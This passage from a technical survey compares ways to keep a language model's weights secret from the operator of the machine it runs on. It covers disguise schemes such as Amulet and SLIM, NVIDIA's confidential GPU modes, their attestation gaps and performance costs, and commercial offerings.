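| Zhou and colleagues' extension | About 60 MB for Llama 2 7B (estimate) | About the same as ArrowCloak | Tested against one attack, not adapted to it |
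| Amulet | 64 MiB for the input of Llama 2 7B, and far more for the output (estimate) | 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected GPU | Proofs for single layers, an argument for the whole model |
| SLIM | Small for each matrix, because its mixing matrices are compact | Up to 13.8 times faster than earlier disguises | Evaluations |

Zhou and colleagues' own extension makes each disguised column a combination of two original columns, and mixes the rows in the same way:

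O(W) = M⁻¹(W + S + L)N

M and N are secret matrices with only two nonzero entries in each row and column, so multiplying by them takes little compute. The enclave sends the GPU XM instead of X, so that M and M⁻¹ cancel. It then removes N and the masks from the result. The estimate of 60 MB assumes four bytes per number and a mask of rank 2. An early SGX chip could hold 60 MB, but the enclave has to process all the original weights again whenever it changes its secrets.

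Against this scheme, the surrogate's average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 62.2%, about the same as the black-box baseline. However, Zhou and colleagues did not adapt their existing attack to the new disguise, and they make no formal claim of security. Results also varied. On one task, the surrogate of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights scored 67%, compared with a baseline of 51%.

They measured 903 milliseconds for one BERT-base layer with 768 tokens, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. The GPU was calculating for less than 5 of the 903 milliseconds, so a better GPU would make almost no difference. Nearly all the rest went on disguising inputs, moving data and correcting results. Their prototype ran Python inside the enclave, so better software could be much faster.

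### Amulet: leaving the disguise on

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, avoid most of that traffic by not removing the disguise between layers. They use dense secret matrices, which mix every column with every other:

O(W) = A⁻¹WB

If the input arrives as XA, the GPU calculates XA·A⁻¹WB = XWB. The result is now disguised by B, and the next layer's weights begin with B⁻¹, which cancels B. Another secret matrix mixes the rows of X. While the model runs, the enclave only disguises the input and removes the disguise from the final output.

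Activation functions don't work on numbers that have been mixed together. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to 3 and −5 separately and adding the results gives 3, but applying it to their sum gives 0. Before each activation, Amulet therefore has the GPU multiply the mixture by prepared matrices that turn it into a shuffled list, padded with extra values. ReLU works on a shuffled list, and further matrices then restore the mixture.

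In tests on a laptop with an early version of SGX and an RTX 2070 graphics card, Amulet did not change the models' answers and was 8 to 9 times faster than running a model entirely in the enclave. GPT-2 models, up to the XL version with about 1.5 billion weights, took roughly 2.9 times as long with Amulet as on the unprotected GPU.

The language models in these tests classified sentences, which takes one pass through the model. Generating text takes a pass for every token, and the enclave has to make new matrices for the activations before each pass. For GPT-2 small, this preparation took 0.72 seconds. In Llama 2 7B, the activation works on 11,008 numbers, so each matrix has at least 121 million entries. Its 32 layers would need 3.9 billion new entries per token, more than half the number of weights in the model. At the same rate, the preparation would take about 25 seconds per token, which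 is no better than paging a 4-bit Llama 2 7B through an early EPC. The enclave could make the matrices while the device is idle, but at four bytes per entry, those for one token would fill 15.5 GB.

The final layer is another difficulty because the enclave keeps a secret square matrix as wide as the model's output. This matrix is tiny for a classifier with two answers, but it would take 4.1 GB for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A designer would probably have to treat the final layer differently.

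Disguising Llama 2's weights would also require a new way to handle normalisation. GPT-2 subtracts the average from each vector before rescaling it, which removes a constant that Amulet's disguise adds. Llama 2 only rescales, so the constant would stay.

Unlike most of the other disguises, Amulet comes with proofs. Mao and colleagues set out to prove that, for each layer on its own, what the attacker sees contains exactly zero information about the weights, however many questions the attacker asks. That seems too strong, because doubling every weight in W would double every number in A⁻¹WB, so the disguised matrix must reveal something about the weights' overall size. This leak may be harmless, but it suggests that the proofs don't quite apply to the ordinary decimal numbers Amulet calculates with.

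The proofs cover single layers, and extending them to the whole model leaves a bigger gap. Mao and colleagues argue that combining the layers reveals nothing more, because the layers run one after another. But neighbouring layers share a secret matrix, and each transformer block adds its result back to its input, so the input and output need the same disguise. One secret matrix therefore protects many weight matrices, and the proofs don't cover what an attacker could learn from those matrices together. ArrowCloak failed because of the same kind of sharing, among columns instead of layers. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the researchers who broke ArrowCloak tried to attack Amulet.

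### SLIM: mixing in small blocks

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, ICML 2026) also lets disguised results pass through several layers before they return to the enclave, but it builds the disguise from Householder matrices, which take much less computation than Amulet's. A Householder matrix is a reflection described by a single vector. For two numbers, one such matrix turns (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, −0.8a − 0.6b). Applying it again gives back (a, b), so the enclave can undo the mixing as easily as it applied it.

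SLIM divides the columns into blocks, mixes the columns within each block using a separate reflection for each, and then shuffles all the columns. Repeating these steps gradually mixes numbers across blocks. The enclave needs to store only one vector per block and the order of each shuffle. Wang, Guan and colleagues report speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier disguises, but this figure doesn't measure the slowdown relative to an ordinary GPU.

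SLIM's claim of strong security is based on evaluations. Reflections and shuffles never change lengths or angles, so if SLIM applies them only to the columns of a matrix, the lengths of its rows and the angles between them stay the same. An attacker with the public base model would know roughly what they should be. Older schemes failed because they preserved the directions of columns, so a new attack on SLIM would probably try to use these row lengths and angles first, though preserving them isn't in itself a break.

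## Do confidential GPUs remove the limit?

Confidential GPUs largely remove the limit for a company that can choose the server. They have a TEE mode that closes the GPU's memory to the rest of the machine, which makes it secure memory. The NVIDIA H100 that Chrapek and colleagues tested has 94 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Eight newer B200s can just about hold Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The whole model then runs on GPUs, often only a few percent slower than without protection. But the GPU still depends on a CPU TEE, and phones and consumer graphics cards don't have this mode.

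### From the enclave to the GPU

An ordinary GPU exposes the weights in a transfer buffer in RAM, on the PCIe link and in its own memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to protect them in all three places. It was introduced with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and is also available on Blackwell (the B200 and B300).

Suppose the hospital's server has a confidential GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how such a machine starts. With the company's key server added, it goes roughly like this:

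1. The GPU boots in confidential mode. A hardware firewall stops the CPU from reading the protected part of the GPU's memory, which is most of it.
2. The hospital's software starts a confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP and assigns the GPU to it.
3. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a secret session key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard way to agree on a key over a line that others can read.
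4. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, using a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. A verifier checks this report together with the CPU's own attestation.
5. If both are in order, the company's key server sends the virtual machine the key to the weights.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory and encrypts them again with the session key. It puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a piece of ordinary RAM that the GPU is allowed to read.
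7. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into its protected memory. From then on it calculates with plaintext weights at full speed.

The hospital can read the bounce buffer, but the buffer holds only ciphertext. A PCIe analyser like the one Zhu and colleagues used would also record only ciphertext.

Unlike the current encryption of the server's RAM, this encryption also prevents replay attacks, because the sender and the receiver each count the messages and include the count in the encryption.

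In confidential mode the GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. The server's maintenance controller, which can normally reach almost everything in the machine, gets only basic information about the card's health.

### Two designs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator, meaning a GPU or a similar chip, in a confidential system.

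One approach is native support, where the accelerator has its own TEE. If only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights, the CPU just passes along ciphertext and needs no TEE. Otherwise, a program in a CPU enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so the system needs two TEEs.

The other design connects a CPU enclave to an ordinary accelerator. The hardware can ensure that only the enclave reaches the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for it, or by using memory that one side can only write and the other can only read. Alternatively, the designer can treat a whole virtual machine as the enclave and attach the accelerator to that. Either way, the weights still cross the link to the accelerator unencrypted.

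NVIDIA's GPUs support confidential computing natively, but the design uses two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. This is the weaker design for the hospital's server because the CPU handles the key and the plaintext weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against memory interposers, cheap boards placed in the server's memory sockets to capture data, among NVIDIA's goals. But that protection would have to come from the CPU, and the TEE.fail attack got past both the CPU's attestation and NVIDIA's. If only the accelerator could obtain the key to the weights, an interposer on the CPU's memory would capture only ciphertext.

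### Which models fit

The H100 NVL has 94 GB. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found 183 GB usable, with confidential mode taking a fixed 0.7 GB of that. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, observed 267 GiB, or 287 GB, on a B300. Dividing the size of the weights by these figures gives the minimum number of GPUs:

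| Model | Weights | H100 NVL | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 16 bits | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 8 bits | 70 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 4 bits | 203 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8 bits | 405 GB | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 bits | 800 GB | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 15 | 8 | 5 |

The KV cache also takes up GPU memory. The 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits leaves 24 GB free on an H100 NVL, enough for the keys and values of about 73,000 tokens if nothing else used the space. Kimi K3 leaves only 64 GB free across eight B200s, and the scaling factors for its 4-bit weights would take some of that. Eight B300s would leave almost 900 GB.

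The number of GPUs often has to be higher than in the table, because NVIDIA supports only certain numbers of GPUs per confidential virtual machine. On Hopper, a virtual machine gets either one GPU or all eight in a particular type of server, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). The H100 NVL is a plug-in card that isn't used in those servers, so the figures above 1 in its column are hypothetical. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang found that a virtual machine could have one, two, four or eight GPUs. DeepSeek V4-Pro would therefore need four B300s, and Kimi K3 would need all eight.

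### Speed on one H100

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on an H100 NVL rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, with the smallest loss for large batches and long inputs.

Confidential mode adds no overhead to the GPU's calculations. The overhead comes from sending commands and data over the encrypted link, and it stays about the same however much work the GPU does.

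A confidential GPU is much faster than a CPU enclave, but it isn't always cheaper. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost per token at cloud prices and found that the GPU cost up to twice as much for small batches. The two cost the same at a batch size of 128. A hospital with a few doctors asking short questions might do better with a small model in a CPU enclave.

### More than one H100

NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over a fast link called NVLink, which is not encrypted on Hopper. The eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all the GPUs and the switches between them, so that no other customer shares the link. Jain and colleagues write that confidential mode encrypts NVLink on both Hopper and Blackwell, but NVIDIA's white paper and release notes contradict this for Hopper.

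A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. It adds that an attacker may struggle to find an analyser because NVLink is proprietary. The weights are also less exposed on NVLink than on an unencrypted PCIe link, because each GPU normally loads its own share of the model from the CPU and keeps it, so NVLink then carries mostly activations rather than weights.

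A company could instead spread the model over several confidential machines with one H100 each. This is slow because confidential mode doesn't work with GPUDirect RDMA, which sends data straight from a GPU to the network. The data has to go through the CPU, and Chrapek and colleagues put the resulting limit at 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential mode. Encrypting the network traffic can add an overhead of up to 90%.

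How much this matters depends on how the company divides the model. For example, Llama 2 70B at 16 bits needs two H100 NVLs. Each token's vector has 8,192 numbers, so the vectors for a 4,096-token prompt take 67 MB.

- If one GPU holds the first 40 layers and the other holds the last 40, the vectors cross the network once. That takes 22 milliseconds at 3 GB per second.
- If each GPU holds half of every matrix, an arrangement called tensor parallelism, the GPUs have to add up their partial results twice in each of the 80 layers. Each GPU then sends 160 × 67 MB, or 10.7 GB. That takes 3.6 seconds at 3 GB per second, and 0.27 seconds at 40.

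Tensor parallelism would be a poor choice over this network, even though it lets both GPUs work on the same token at the same time.

### What Blackwell encrypts

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, and one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight of them. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA still limited a B200 virtual machine to one GPU, but called the restriction temporary. By mid-2026 Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight B200s in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB per second between two B300s in one confidential virtual machine, 170 times the rate between H100 machines.

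Asad and Grunseid found that NVLink encryption reduced the link's bandwidth by 10 to 18% and made small messages between GPUs about four times slower.

Yin and Wang also point out a gap in attestation. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, decides how the switches route traffic between the GPUs. A cloud customer can verify the CPU and each GPU, but not this program or the routes it has set. In the hospital example, the hospital would control this program. Encryption should keep misrouted traffic unreadable, but the company would have to rely on that because it couldn't check the routing.

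Whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory is less clear. Chrapek and colleagues say it does, and count this as the fix for one of the H100's main weaknesses, but they had no Blackwell GPU to test. Most of the other evidence points the other way, at least for the large data-centre GPUs:

- Yin and Wang describe this memory as "firewalled, not encrypted", on the B300 as well as on Hopper. They take this from an earlier study of the architecture.
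- Jain and colleagues say the same of Hopper and Blackwell. They argue that encryption would slow down every read, and that a GPU reads all of a dense model's weights on each pass.
- NVIDIA's release notes say that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for smaller servers, encrypts traffic to its "external video memory". The entry for the B200 has no such statement.
- The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur never plainly says that data-centre GPUs encrypt their memory. It does mention, in a passage about hypervisors, keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories".

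Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they assumed the system was secure and measured only speed. Speed measurements can't show whether the weights are encrypted there. On the B300, confidential mode did not change the speed of a long chain of matrix multiplications and slowed a separate memory test by 9%, but a good encryption circuit might be fast enough to produce those results.

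The statement by Chrapek and colleagues is therefore right about NVLink and the RTX PRO 6000, but probably wrong about the B200 and B300. The difference may be due to where the memory sits. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board, where someone could attach a probe. The B200 and B300, like the H100, have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the GPU chip. There is no socket for an interposer, so an attacker would have to open the package. Jain and colleagues still warn that hardware probing or a firmware flaw could expose the weights, since only access control protects them in HBM.

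### What Blackwell's protection costs

Published throughput losses on Blackwell range from almost nothing to nearly 60%, depending mostly on the software and the type of request. Yin and Wang measured the largest loss with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran up to 2.42 times slower in confidential mode on one B300.

Each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, the command goes over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without confidential mode and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

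185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step.

A step had taken 4.5 milliseconds, so throughput fell by a third. Software can record the list of commands once and submit it as a single unit, called a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Popular serving programs also save time by copying finished tokens to the CPU while the GPU works on the next ones. Confidential mode makes these copies wait for each other, so the GPU sits idle. Yin and Wang found that on a B300 this optimisation slowed serving down, and that turning it off with one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed.

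NVIDIA published its own measurements in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, with software it had adapted for confidential mode.

| Model and software | GPUs | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 H100 NVL | 4.4 to 7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 B200 | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
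| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), adapted software | 4 B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 8 B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Two dense models of 27 and 31 billion weights, standard software | 1 B300 | 13 to 14% | Yin and Wang |
| Two mixture-of-experts models, standard software | 1 B300 | 25 to 28% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software | B300 server | 1 to 7.5% | NVIDIA |

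NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance fairly describes some of its results, but not the 7.5% loss in the same table. The Blackwell measurements cited here also all come from people with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala. Still, both pairs report large losses with standard software, which a seller wouldn't want to advertise. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and ran most tests once, so their results are better evidence for large effects than for differences of a few percent.

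The loss also depends on the workload. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. Training, where the GPUs exchange data constantly, was 10 to 13% slower.

Loading the model can take much longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load gpt-oss-120b with the default software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote for confidential mode. At the default rate, Kimi K3 would take an hour and 45 minutes.

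In principle, Blackwell GPUs don't need the bounce buffer, because a standard called TDISP lets them read the virtual machine's memory directly while the hardware encrypts the link. The CPU, firmware and drivers must also support TDISP. When Yin and Wang tested the B300 in May 2026, mainstream software did not yet support it.

### Whole racks

The generation after Blackwell extends the protected area beyond one server. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes all the processors and the links between them as a single security domain. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus and is the first to offer confidential computing at this scale. NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production.

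NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. That is enough for about 10 trillion weights at 16 bits, or for 14 copies of Kimi K3 at 4 bits. NVIDIA promises nearly the same speed with encryption as without it, but its figures for Blackwell suggest that this will depend on the software.

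### What companies sell

Chrapek and colleagues report that in 2025 only Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100's confidential mode in production, and no cloud offered Blackwell's. Smaller providers have since added confidential mode. Corvex, an AI cloud company, put confidential B200 servers into production on March 3, 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*.

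Many commercial services use the technology to protect the customer's data, not the model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes one from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, that hides customers' prompts from both Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't leak data. The hospital example needs the same general kind of hardware, but it must hide the model owner's weights from the customer.

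Products for that case are newer. In April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run its closed Gemini models in their own data centres, on Blackwell servers with confidential computing. On October 21, 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, for developers of frontier models who want to use dedicated servers they don't own. 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina, says that the servers can belong to a cloud company or an enterprise, and that the system protects both the model and the data.

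An enterprise's own server is the harder of the two to protect, because the customer has physical access to it and NVIDIA's white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. A model owner might accept that risk for a bank or hospital with a signed contract and a reputation to lose, but not for an unknown buyer.

### Hardware without a confidential mode

Confidential mode needs both a supported GPU and a server processor with TDX or SEV-SNP, so it doesn't work on ordinary PCs. NVIDIA supports it on data-centre GPUs from Hopper onwards and on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, but not on consumer cards such as the RTX 4090. The Server Edition card has 96 GB of memory and doesn't need a special eight-GPU server, so it is probably the simplest option for a customer with a small server room.

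A recent GPU doesn't necessarily support confidential computing. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, has a Blackwell GPU, but a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* on the company's forum says the computer has no confidential computing support.

Many servers have GPUs that are too old to support confidential computing. Chrapek and colleagues note that the A100, the generation before the H100, doesn't support it. Neither do partitions made with Multi-Instance GPU. Customers often choose older or shared GPUs to save money, and they would have to buy or rent more expensive hardware to get this protection.

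Phones have no equivalent of NVIDIA's mode, although TZ-LLM partly makes up for this by using the phone's neural processor from within TrustZone. On a PC with a consumer graphics card, a company that wants the GPU's speed still has to decide which weights to leave outside the enclave and whether to disguise them.
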